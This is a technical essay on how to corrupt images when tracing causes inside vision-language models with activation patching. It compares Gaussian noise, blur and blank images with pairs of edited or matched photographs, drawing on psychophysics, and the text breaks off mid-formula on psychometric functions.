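# How to Corrupt an Image When Tracing Causes Inside a Vision-Language Model: Methods from Psychophysics

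## How causal tracing works in a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces either more text or a score for how well the two match. If the image shows a brown cow and the text asks for the colour of the animal, the model should answer "brown". Causal tracing is a method for finding which parts of the network carry such an answer. An experimenter corrupts the image until the answer changes or weakens, copies internal states from the run on the intact image into the run on the corrupted one, and records which copied states restore the right answer. Many papers call this activation patching. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned. Researchers extended it from language models to VLMs in 2023.

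Researchers corrupt images by adding noise, blurring the picture, covering parts of it or replacing it with another picture, and they have no common standard for choosing among these. The reasons this choice matters depend on how image information travels through the model and what causal tracing measures.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Most VLMs first cut the image into small square patches, which a vision encoder turns into vectors called visual tokens. The encoder and the language model behind it are usually transformers, stacks of layers in which every token has a vector, its hidden state, that each layer updates. In each layer, attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (MLP) processes each token on its own. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language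 Models* that information moves between positions in the language model only through attention. Anything the image contributes to the answer must therefore pass from image to text through attention in some layer.

VLMs differ in where that crossing happens. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced BLIP, which keeps image and text in separate networks. Its image encoder cuts a 384 × 384 pixel image into patches 16 pixels wide, which gives a 24 × 24 grid, and adds one token that summarises the whole image, for 577 vectors in all. A text network, the question encoder, then processes the question. Each of its blocks has a cross-attention layer through which the question tokens draw information from the image vectors. Information flows only from image to text, so the 577 vectors stay fixed while the question encoder runs, and every block uses the same ones. An answer decoder takes the question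 encoder's output and writes the answer.

LLaVA puts visual and text tokens into one sequence. *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the 2023 paper that introduced it, describes a trained matrix $W$ that converts the image encoder's features $Z_v$ into visual tokens $H_v = W Z_v$ with the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a two-layer MLP and takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). With patches 14 pixels wide, that makes 576 visual tokens. These come before the question, and the language model runs self-attention over the whole sequence, with each token attending only to itself and earlier tokens. Question tokens can therefore attend to the visual tokens, but not the reverse, so the hidden states of the visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks. The model produces its answer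 at the last position. Image information can reach that position when the final token attends to the visual tokens (the direct route) or to question tokens that have already taken up image information (the text-mediated route).

The Qwen models also use a joint sequence but shorten it first. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model groups neighbouring patch features and passes each group through a two-layer MLP. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the group size as 2 × 2 features per visual token. Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which adds features from several depths of the vision encoder to the language model's first three layers (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). In causal tracing, adding noise to the visual tokens at the language model's input therefore leaves the DeepStack features clean, while changing the pixels corrupts both.

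Token counts vary widely as a result. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces seven models, with counts ranging from a median of 70 in Qwen3.5-9B to 576 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of the seven, Gemma 4 12B, has no vision encoder. A linear projection sends 280 visual tokens straight into the language model, so there are no encoder states to restore.

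### The three runs

Tracing needs three runs of the same model on the same question.

In the clean run, the model receives the original image. The experimenter saves the hidden states at every layer and position of interest and records the output, such as the probability of "brown".

In the corrupted run, the model receives either the corrupted image or the original image with corrupted visual tokens, and the probability of "brown" falls. This lower probability is the baseline for measuring any improvement.

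The patched run starts as a repeat of the corrupted run. At one chosen layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden states at a set of positions $S$ with the saved clean ones and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} h_i^{\text{clean}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ h_i^{\text{corrupted}} & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers then run as usual on this mixture. If the model answers "brown" again, the restored states were enough to recover the answer in that setting. Repeating the patched run across layers and positions maps where in the network restoring states recovers the answer. The patch can range from one vector to all the visual tokens at a layer, and it can also target the output of a single attention head or MLP.

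Some entries in such a map are known in advance. Restoring the last token after the last layer always restores the clean output, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. Such results are still useful for testing the code. Bhutani and colleagues require that restoring every clean state at the first patchable point reproduces the clean answer, and that setting the states at each patch site to zero changes at least one answer. Without these checks, a patch that silently failed to run would look like a component with no effect.

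Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring clean states tests whether those states are sufficient, and that a component can matter without being sufficient. If the answer needs two components at once, restoring only one leaves the answer wrong, so both look irrelevant. The reverse experiment, which pastes corrupted states into a clean run, would detect both, but it misses components that can substitute for each other. A restored state also contains the results of all the clean layers before it, so high recovery at layer 15 is good evidence that the information is present there but weak evidence that layer 15 computed it.

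### Measuring recovery

The usual score is the share of the lost performance that the patch brings back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.55 in the patched run. The corruption lowered the probability by 0.70 and the patch raised it by 0.35, so recovery is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean probability. Recovery can also exceed 1, if the patch raises the probability above its clean value, or be negative, if the patch lowers it below its corrupted value.

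Recovery is unreliable when the clean-corrupted gap is small, because an error in the patched output changes recovery by that error divided by the gap. In the example, raising the patched probability by 0.02 raises recovery only from 0.50 to 0.53. But if a weaker corruption lowers the answer's probability only from 0.30 to 0.26, a patched probability of 0.28 gives a recovery of 0.50, and 0.30 gives 1.00. A fresh sample of noise could easily produce that 0.02 difference and make a component that seemed to restore half of the lost probability seem to restore all of it. If the corruption slightly raises the probability, the denominator becomes negative and the ratio loses its meaning.

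Published values vary widely. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced the vision encoders of several VLMs and reported the contribution of the most influential visual token. It averaged 0.54 for Qwen-2.5 under a diffusion-style noise, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over ten runs. For SmolVLM under blur, it was −0.49 in a single run. A small gap is only one possible cause of such figures, but anyone who reports a recovery should also report the gap.

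One remedy, used by Bhutani and colleagues, is to trace only questions that the model answers correctly on the clean image and wrongly on the degraded one. They look for a severity of blur, noise or darkness that lowers accuracy by about 15 points, and their score is the share of the lost correct answers that the intervention restores. This makes the measurement more stable, but the choice of questions then depends on the corruption.

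The output can be a probability or a logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to candidate answers before it converts them to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. With only two possible answers, it equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct one. The clean, corrupted and patched probabilities of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.55 become logit differences of 2.20, −1.39 and 0.20, and recovery is 0.44 instead of 0.50. The two measures of recovery differ more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the clean probability is 0.99, the corrupted one 0.01 and the patched one 0.10, recovery is 0.09 by probability and 0.26 by logit difference. This happens because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the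 starting point.

On a single question with two answers, the metrics at least rank all patches in the same order. With more answers, or an average over many questions, the order can change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL and compared the last token of a subject's name with the middle tokens. Under noise, the last token's total effect was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens by probability but 0.77 times by logit difference, so a researcher would pick a different site depending on the metric.

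Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. In a second task, Zhang and Nanda looked for two attention heads already known to hurt performance. Their corruption had pushed the correct answer down to an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most, and they missed one of the heads. With logit difference, they found both, but this metric can also give false positives. The corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer, and a patch that merely disrupts the model lowers that answer's score, which looks like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer logit difference, but advise checking the scores of the correct and wrong answers separately.

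Logit difference also requires a specific wrong answer. If the corrupted image is a second photograph, such as one of a black cow, "black" is the obvious choice. With noise, the experimenter has to take the wrong answer from elsewhere, such as the options of a multiple-choice question.

### From facts in GPT to colours in BLIP

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the noise version of the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, here "The Space Needle", and left the other words intact. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and they drew ten noise samples for each prompt.

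Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues then restored hidden states one at a time. As expected, states near the end of the prompt in the last layers had a strong effect. Unexpectedly, so did states at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to the noise, or a fraction of about 0.47. Restoring runs of ten MLP outputs around that site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject.

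Meng and colleagues noted that tracing depends on a rule for creating an input that lacks the information needed for the answer, so their finding might depend on the rule they chose. They tried other rules: noise on one additional token, noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and uniform noise. The same site stood out each time. However, when they used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was so small that they could hardly detect the effects of single states. Every variant was some form of random noise on the embeddings, so these checks support the result only within that family of corruptions.

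In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to BLIP. They used colour questions from COCO-QA, a dataset of photographs with one-word answers, because BLIP answered 80% of those correctly. It scored only 3% on counting questions, largely because it writes numbers as digits and the dataset uses words. They left the question unchanged and corrupted the image's representation after the vision encoder. For each image, they drew one noise sample from a normal distribution with mean 1 and multiplied all 577 patch embeddings by it. They then restored the state of one token at one layer, first in the question encoder and then in the answer decoder, and computed recovery from the probability of the correct colour.

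Meng and colleagues applied noise to the words that named the subject, but Palit and colleagues applied it to the whole image, including both the cow and the grass. They multiplied every patch by the same sample, which rescaled the embeddings without scrambling one patch relative to another. They set the standard deviation at 5, so about two in five draws are negative and flip the sign of whatever they multiply. They chose this value after trying settings from 0.1 to 30 on 200 images and measuring the average recovery over all layers and tokens. With little noise, nearly every patch seemed to aid recovery when restored, and with a lot of noise, almost none did. At a few settings the average was even negative. They picked a value in between and did not explain why recovery does not fall steadily as the noise grows.

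At that setting, averaged over 200 images, the large effects were in the last of the question encoder's twelve layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process image and language separately until the end, or that the final layers may override small contributions from earlier ones.

BLIP's architecture makes the second reading at least as plausible as the first. A clean state restored at an early layer passes through all the later blocks, and each block brings in information from the 577 corrupted vectors again through cross-attention. A state restored at the final layer goes straight to the decoder. Late layers could therefore dominate the map even if the colour entered the question tokens much earlier. The layers where restoration has an effect also depend on which tokens the experimenter restores. Bhutani and colleagues restored all the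 visual tokens in joint-sequence models, rather than single question tokens, and found the opposite pattern. Restoration worked in early layers but lost its effect in later ones, after the text tokens had already received the visual information they needed.

Noise is still in use. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it at three standard deviations to all visual tokens in four VLM families, which is enough to reduce accuracy to chance. It scores each patch by logit difference.

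### The corrupted run as baseline

Recovery is measured relative to the corrupted run, so the choice of corruption affects what tracing can find. Patching replaces a component's corrupted state with its clean one. If the two states are the same, patching changes nothing and the component's recovery is exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. Tracing can therefore find only components whose states differ between the two runs.

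Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence identifies the parts of the model that register the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that deal with the landmark. Similarly, if the corrupted image shows a black cow in the same field, the parts that recognise a cow behave alike in both runs, so the map shows mostly the parts that respond to colour. A blank grey image removes the cow and the field along with the colour, so the map will include everything that responds to any of them. Blur removes fine detail but may leave the colour largely in place, in which case there is little for a patch to recover. Noise on the embeddings can remove the colour but also put the network into states that no photograph would produce, and a patch may then raise the recovery score by repairing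 that disturbance. A recovery of 0.5 at the same layer could therefore mean something different in each of the four experiments.

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has long worked on a similar problem without access to internal states. An observer looks for a faint pattern in random visual noise and reports on each trial whether it was there, while the experimenter records the noise. In the standard model, summarised by Murray, Bennett and Sekuler in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, the observer multiplies the brightness at each position by a weight and bases the response on the sum. The set of weights is called the template. Internal noise, which varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus does not, can disturb the sum. The experimenter estimates the template by sorting the noise fields according to the stimulus and the response,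 as Ahumada (2001) describes in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*. The resulting map is a classification image. The technique began in research on hearing, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*. It recovers the template without bias only if the observer adds up weighted inputs, an assumption that *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls strong. A VLM can take the observer's place, with its answer as the response and the corruption as the random perturbation. The main difference is that causal tracing needs the perturbation only to make the model fail, while a psychophysicist treats the exact noise on every trial as data.

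## The case for pairs of meaningful images

One way to corrupt an image is to replace it with another sensible image that differs in one respect that changes the correct answer, such as a black cow in place of a brown one. Supporters of this method argue that a VLM processes the second image like any other, so the corrupted run lacks the original answer but otherwise works normally, whereas noise may push the model off-distribution, into internal states unlike those of ordinary use. The argument comes from research on language models.

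### Noise and word replacement in language models

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key words with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", a prompt that could occur in ordinary use and has its own answer, "Rome".

They first retested Meng and colleagues' finding that middle-layer MLPs recall facts. On 145 pairs of prompts, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject's name in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with word replacement. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. Noise did not exaggerate every peak, however. When another model, GPT-J, did addition and subtraction, replacing the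 numbers gave effects up to four times more concentrated than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched.

A second task gave some evidence of what noise does inside a model. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads called name movers, which attend to the right name and copy it into the answer. On clean prompts, they gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads worked the same way and attended to "John". When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the heads that steer the name movers gave a recovery of 1.04 with word replacement but only 0.49 with noise.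 The noise had apparently disturbed other inputs to the name movers, which this patch could not repair.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words whenever possible and using noise where no suitable replacement exists. They called their evidence tentative and said only that noise could "conceivably" give illusory results. Their advice still influences research on VLMs. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), for example, cites it to justify using edited copies of images instead of noise.

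### Pairs of photographs

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) extended word replacement to images. The researchers paired photographs whose labels differ in one property and traced BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The photographs came from three datasets. SVO-Probes labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, so a puppy lying on grass can be paired with a goat lying on grass. MIT-States labels objects with their states, such as a modern or an ancient building. The third dataset contains small greyscale photographs of faces showing one of seven emotions, including neutral. For each pair, the researchers wrote a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

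The tracing covered 500 questions per task, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. The sample was selective, because BLIP scored 66.1% on faces, 44.6% on MIT-States and only 16.1% on SVO-Probes. Many of the failures were probably answers in the wrong form, since guessing between two options would give 50% and the scoring required an exact match, including capital letters and verb endings.

To compare image pairs with noise, Golovanevsky and colleagues restored the output of one module at a time, at one layer and one text token, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In BLIP, restoring MLPs in the middle layers had a clear effect with image pairs, whereas with noise only the last MLP layer did. Self-attention effects were also largest at the token for the correct answer with pairs, but not with noise. The noise result resembles that of Palit and colleagues, who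 also used noise and found the largest effects in BLIP's final layers. However, the score was the raw difference in probability, not divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a fair comparison would also match the two corruptions for strength.

The researchers then used replacement to look for important attention heads, corrupting either the image or the answer options in the question. Three of BLIP's cross-attention heads stood out on all three datasets. A head in layer 3 mattered under both kinds of corruption, and it attended to the part of the image that a word named. A head in layer 5 stood out only when they corrupted the image, and a head in layer 0 only when they corrupted the text. In LLaVA, single heads had almost no effect at the token for the correct answer. The largest average change in logit difference was 0.016 there, compared with 0.4 at the marker that opens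 the model's reply. Unlike BLIP's layer-3 head, LLaVA's important heads did not link words to the matching parts of the image.

The puppy and the goat come from separate photographs, which can also differ in lighting, pose, camera distance and the grass itself. Golovanevsky and colleagues answer this objection by noting that vision transformers recognise objects correctly against many backgrounds. That is evidence about the final classification, but tracing depends on internal states, which can differ even when the classification is the same. Averaging over 500 questions should cancel differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not those that correlate with the object. If goats usually stand near fences and puppies near people, tracing may pick out components that respond to fences. This probably matters more for some tasks than others. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*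 (2026), which traces safety judgements, pairs with only local pixel changes gave the same layers as the original pairs, and noise gave layers within two of those.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also tested pairs with more closely matched backgrounds. They masked part of a clean photograph and had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fill it with the new subject, action or object, for instance to turn a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The resulting maps for BLIP looked very similar to those from photograph pairs. The two kinds of pair have different flaws, since photographs differ in background and the generator sometimes added defects such as extra fingers, so neither flaw is likely to be the only cause of the shared pattern. They compared the maps by eye, however, and the edits worked better with simple words such as "grass" than with "meadow".

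### The argument from middle layers

Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that the map from pairs is more trustworthy than the map from noise because it highlights middle-layer MLPs, which earlier research had repeatedly found to be important, while the map from noise misses them. Their main example of that research is the work of Meng and colleagues on factual recall.

This argument is weak, because Meng and colleagues identified the middle layers using Gaussian noise. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with word replacement, the text counterpart of image pairs, the middle-layer peak shrank. If we judged corruption methods by their agreement with Meng and colleagues' finding, we would have favoured noise over replacement in GPT-2 XL. The tasks are also very different. Meng and colleagues studied a language model recalling a fact about a named subject, and BLIP need not use the same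 relative depth to identify an animal in a photograph.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite studies that locate syntactic and task-specific information in middle layers. Those studies do not depend on noise, but they mostly show that the information is present there, not that BLIP needs it for these questions. The maps from image pairs and from word replacement are similar, which is slightly better evidence because the two methods change different inputs. Both methods still work by replacement, so they could miss the same things.

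BLIP cross-attends to the corrupted image repeatedly, which could make late layers look important. But this happens whether the corrupted image shows a goat or noise, so it doesn't explain why the two maps differ. Showing that the map from image pairs is the correct one would require a test that doesn't assume where the answer should be, such as disabling the middle-layer MLPs on intact images and checking whether BLIP fails.

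### Editing one property at a time

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, objected that pairs of photographs and loosely guided diffusion edits can change the background or the main object along with the intended property. Their method edits only the region the question is about. They sorted yes-or-no questions from GQA, a large dataset of questions about photographs, into three levels: attribute questions about colour or material, object questions about whether something is in the picture, and relation questions about positions or actions.

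For each question, GPT-4o first wrote a version with one changed element, so that "Is the chair made of wood?" became "Is the chair made of metal?" A segmentation model then outlined the chair, and an image editor redrew it in metal. Wang and colleagues checked the edits and discarded about 10%, because the editor had failed to make the change or had altered something else. They then asked the VLM the original question about both images and kept only cases in which it answered correctly on the original and gave a different answer on the edited one. This guarantees that there is something to restore, but it also excludes every edit that the model failed to detect.

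Wang and colleagues traced LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B on a sample drawn from 12,647 questions, and scored each patch by how much it raised the correct answer's logit. Patches for object questions had their main effects at about layers 5 to 10, and those for attribute and relation questions at about layers 9 to 15. They concluded that both models match objects to words before they match colours, materials and relations. At the last token, the most influential attention layer came before the most influential MLP layer in both models (layers 16 and 18 in LLaVA, 13 and 23 in InstructBLIP).

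The order is plausible, since a model might need to locate the chair before identifying its material. But LLaVA answered 93% of the object questions correctly and 77% of the attribute questions, so the later layers may partly reflect harder questions. Replacing a whole object may also change the image more than recolouring it. Comparing the three levels would be safer with edits of similar size and questions of similar difficulty.

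V-SEAM also identifies attention heads for each level. In LLaVA, the helpful heads that recurred across question types within a level differed between attributes, objects and relations, while three harmful heads in the last layers appeared at all three levels. Wang and colleagues found these heads using the original images, not the edited ones. They replaced one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. Amplifying the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, while removing ten random heads left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it does not show that image editing is the best corruption for tracing.

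To support their editing method, Wang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the features that LLaVA's image encoder computes before and after each corruption. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On colour questions, the edits scored 0.92, full redrawing by a diffusion model 0.69 and masking 0.60. Gaussian noise scored from 0.88 at the weakest setting to 0.34 at the strongest. The edits therefore preserve more of the image than masking or strong noise. However, a corruption that changed nothing would score 1, so similarity is informative only alongside the corruption's effect on the answer. It also doesn't directly test whether the model processes the edited image like an ordinary one.

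### Removing objects

An experimenter can also make a pair by removing an object and filling the gap with plausible background (inpainting). *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) uses this technique to measure how much each object contributes to a description of a scene. The paper's method, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, needs no access to a model's internal states, so it also works on closed models.

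GPT-4o listed the objects in each photograph, a segmentation model outlined them, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2 removed them one at a time. Wen and colleagues excluded background such as sky and any object that filled more than 30% of the picture, because removing something that large can make the inpainting model invent a different scene. They ended up with 307 scenes and 1,306 variants, each with one object missing. Every VLM described each image five times in one sentence, and a language model turned the descriptions into vectors. The score of an object $o$ is

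$$\text{score}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j,k=1}^{5}\cos(a_j, b_k),$$

where $a_j$ is the vector for the $j$-th description of the original scene and $b_k$ is the vector for the $k$-th description of the scene without $o$. If removing the object changes the descriptions a lot, their similarity falls and the score rises. Five descriptions of the same picture also differ from one another, so even an irrelevant object scores above zero. The ranking of objects within a scene therefore matters more than the raw score.

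For comparison, 227 people gave 16,603 valid descriptions, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, and the 19 VLMs agreed with people in 57% to 65% of scenes. Random guessing would give about 25%, since each scene had three to six candidates. Compared with the human participants, the models gave more weight to large, central or visually striking objects and less to people in the scene.

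A researcher who chooses by eye which object to remove for causal tracing will therefore sometimes choose one that matters little to the model. Attention maps don't solve this problem. In Qwen3-VL-4B, object rankings from three kinds of attention-based map correlated negatively with the rankings from removal (−0.24 to −0.34). Removal can also fail as a corruption when the model can infer the missing object from the rest of the scene, because patching can't restore an answer that hasn't changed. In one scene, people who saw the version without a fishing rod described the remaining gear as rubbish, while many models still inferred fishing.

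### Editing artefacts

Generated images may contain traces that people overlook but models respond to. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) damaged the centre of photographs, reconstructed it with Stable Diffusion, and compared VLM captions of the original and reconstructed images. The reconstructions often looked plausible, yet captions changed, for example from "a man in a blue shirt" to "a woman in a blue shirt". In a separate vision transformer, the shift in attention grew with depth and was largest in the reconstructed area. If the same happens inside a VLM's encoder, editing could make late layers differ between the two runs for reasons unrelated to the question. However, the experiment does not separate the effects of subtle traces from those of changed content. If the generator drew a woman, the caption should change.

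Wen and colleagues say that neither the models nor the participants detected artefacts in their images, and that artefacts do not explain the gap between them. But their human check asked annotators only whether the target object was gone, not whether the picture looked natural.

A more direct control is to have the editor redraw an image without changing its content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this for 500 images and found that redrawing shifted the answers of Qwen3.5-9B much less than removing an object did, by an average of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that artefacts did not cause most of the change in answers, though they could still alter internal states without altering the answer.

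Using a redrawn image for the clean run too can avoid part of the problem. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) did this in a behavioural study, asking Gemini to reproduce the original photographs so that both kinds of image came from the same generator. Artifacts that the generator leaves everywhere are then present in both runs, so patching cannot detect them, but artifacts specific to the edited region remain. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds an automatic check that accepts an edit only if the target region changes enough and the rest of the image changes very little.

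Discarding bad edits can leave too many pairs with easy, ordinary changes. Image generators tend to produce familiar things, so they may fail more often when asked for an animal with an unusual number of legs than when asked for a cow of another common colour. For some questions, an experimenter can avoid generators. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips photographs horizontally, which turns "left" into "right", and keeps only pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. This method works only for questions about left and right.

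### What a single pair leaves out

Even a perfect pair reveals only the components whose states differ between its two images, and the size of that difference matters too. If $s$ is the score of the correct answer and $h_c$ is the state of component $c$, then for small differences the effect of patching that component is roughly

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_c} \cdot \left(h_c^{\text{clean}} - h_c^{\text{corrupted}}\right).$$

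The first factor is how sensitive the answer is to the component, and the second is how much the pair changes the component's state. Even if the answer is very sensitive to a component, that component will look unimportant if the pair barely changes its state.

In the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda tried two sensible replacements in the same sentence and model, and saw how much the choice of pair matters. They missed at least two of the three name movers when they replaced only the second "John", but found all three when they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names and measured logit difference.

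Likewise, pairing an image of a brown cow with one of a black cow will not reveal how the model finds the cow. To trace that step, an experimenter could pair a picture of a brown cow on the left and a black horse on the right with a picture of a brown horse on the left and a black cow on the right. The animals swap places but the colours don't, so the right answer for the cow's colour changes from brown to black.

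Some pairs also differ in more ways than intended. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patches states from a run on a yellow banana into a run on a blue one, in nine models. Patching the text tokens at the chosen layer changed at most 2% of the answers, while patching the image tokens had almost the same effect as patching all the tokens. The two bananas differ both in colour and in how well they fit what the model learned in training. The second difference is useful here because the paper studies conflicts between images and prior knowledge. It would be a confound in a study of colour alone, where a red and a green apple would make a better pair.

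Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with pairs of inputs that differ in few properties, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a suspected circuit, they advise using pairs that differ in many. The experimenter varies every property the circuit should handle, replaces the states of all components outside the circuit with their states on the corrupted input, and checks that the model still answers correctly.

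## The case for noise, blur and blank images

Noise, blur and blank images work on any picture and require neither an image editor nor a second answer. Many questions have no convenient partner image. To trace how a model reads the invoice number on a scanned page, for example, an experimenter using image pairs would need a second scan with a different number in the same typeface, whereas blurring the page takes one line of code. An experimenter can also adjust noise or blur from harmless to severe, while an image pair usually offers a single step from one answer to another.

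These corruptions don't depend on the question, but they remove some kinds of information far more than others. The same blur can make one question impossible to answer and leave another as easy as before.

### What each corruption removes

An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of light-dark cycles per pixel. Low frequencies carry the layout of a scene and its large areas of colour, and high frequencies carry edges, texture and small print.

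White noise adds an independent random value to each pixel and has equal power, on average, at all spatial frequencies. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so it takes much less noise to hide fine detail than to hide large shapes. Averaging also weakens the noise. A 14 × 14 patch has 196 pixels, and the mean of their noise values has a standard deviation √196 = 14 times smaller than that of a single value. Suppose a brown cow is 60 levels brighter than a black one on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the noise has a standard deviation of 50. Single pixels of the two cows are hard to tell apart, but averaging over a patch reduces the noise to 3.6 levels, and the difference of 60 is about 17 times as large. Software usually clips the noisy pixels to the 0 to 255 range, which lightens dark areas. At this noise level, a pure black patch becomes about 20 levels brighter on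 average.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A parameter σ, in pixels, sets the width of the average. Blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern with frequency $f$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}.$$

With σ = 4, a pattern that completes one cycle per 14 pixels keeps about 20% of its contrast. Broader patterns survive much stronger blur:

| Blur σ (pixels) | One cycle per 14 pixels | One cycle per 56 pixels | One cycle per 224 pixels |
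|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 98% | over 99% |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 85% |
| 32 | 0% | 0.2% | 67% |

A cow's colour can survive a lot of pixel noise or blur, whereas a mild blur is enough to make small print unreadable. Converting the picture to greyscale would remove the cow's hue, though brown and black cows would still differ in brightness.

A blank image removes everything in the original, so the model has to guess the original answer from the question. This shows how much the answer depends on the image. But the model may also answer about the grey rectangle itself. It may answer "grey" when asked for a colour, and when asked whether there is a spoon, "no" is correct for the blank image. If "no" was also correct for the original, there is no wrong answer to repair.

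### Noise on pixels and noise on tokens

Noise added to the visual tokens enters after the vision encoder, so the encoder's states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs and tracing can only cover the language model. Adding noise to the pixels lets tracing cover the encoder too. S and colleagues used pixel noise to trace the encoder, scoring each patch by how well the image matched a text. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the whole image, then restores attention outputs, MLP outputs or hidden states for chosen categories of token.

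Pixel noise and token noise also affect the tokens differently. Token noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the tokens, and therefore nine times their variance. If the token values average about zero, the noisy vector is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as the clean one, and the cosine similarity between them is about 0.32. Most language models rescale vectors to a standard length before each attention and MLP layer, so the original content reaches those layers at about a third of its usual strength, mixed with much stronger noise. Probably no photograph would produce such vectors. With pixel noise, the language model still receives tokens that the encoder can produce, although they may represent the noise as texture.

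Information that many tokens share can survive even heavy token noise. If 100 tokens all carry the same feature of a grassy field and an attention head averages them equally, the noise falls from 3 standard deviations to 0.3. Averaging reduces the noise much less for a small object that occupies only one or two tokens, so token noise may corrupt the cow's ear tag much more than the field.

### Matching corruptions by their effect

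A blur of 4 pixels, pixel noise of 50 levels and token noise of three standard deviations have no common unit. If an experimenter traces a model with two of them and gets different maps, the cause could be the kind of corruption or merely its strength. Psychophysics has a standard tool for comparing such stimuli, the psychometric function, which plots performance against stimulus strength. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual form:

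$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x; \alpha, \beta).$$

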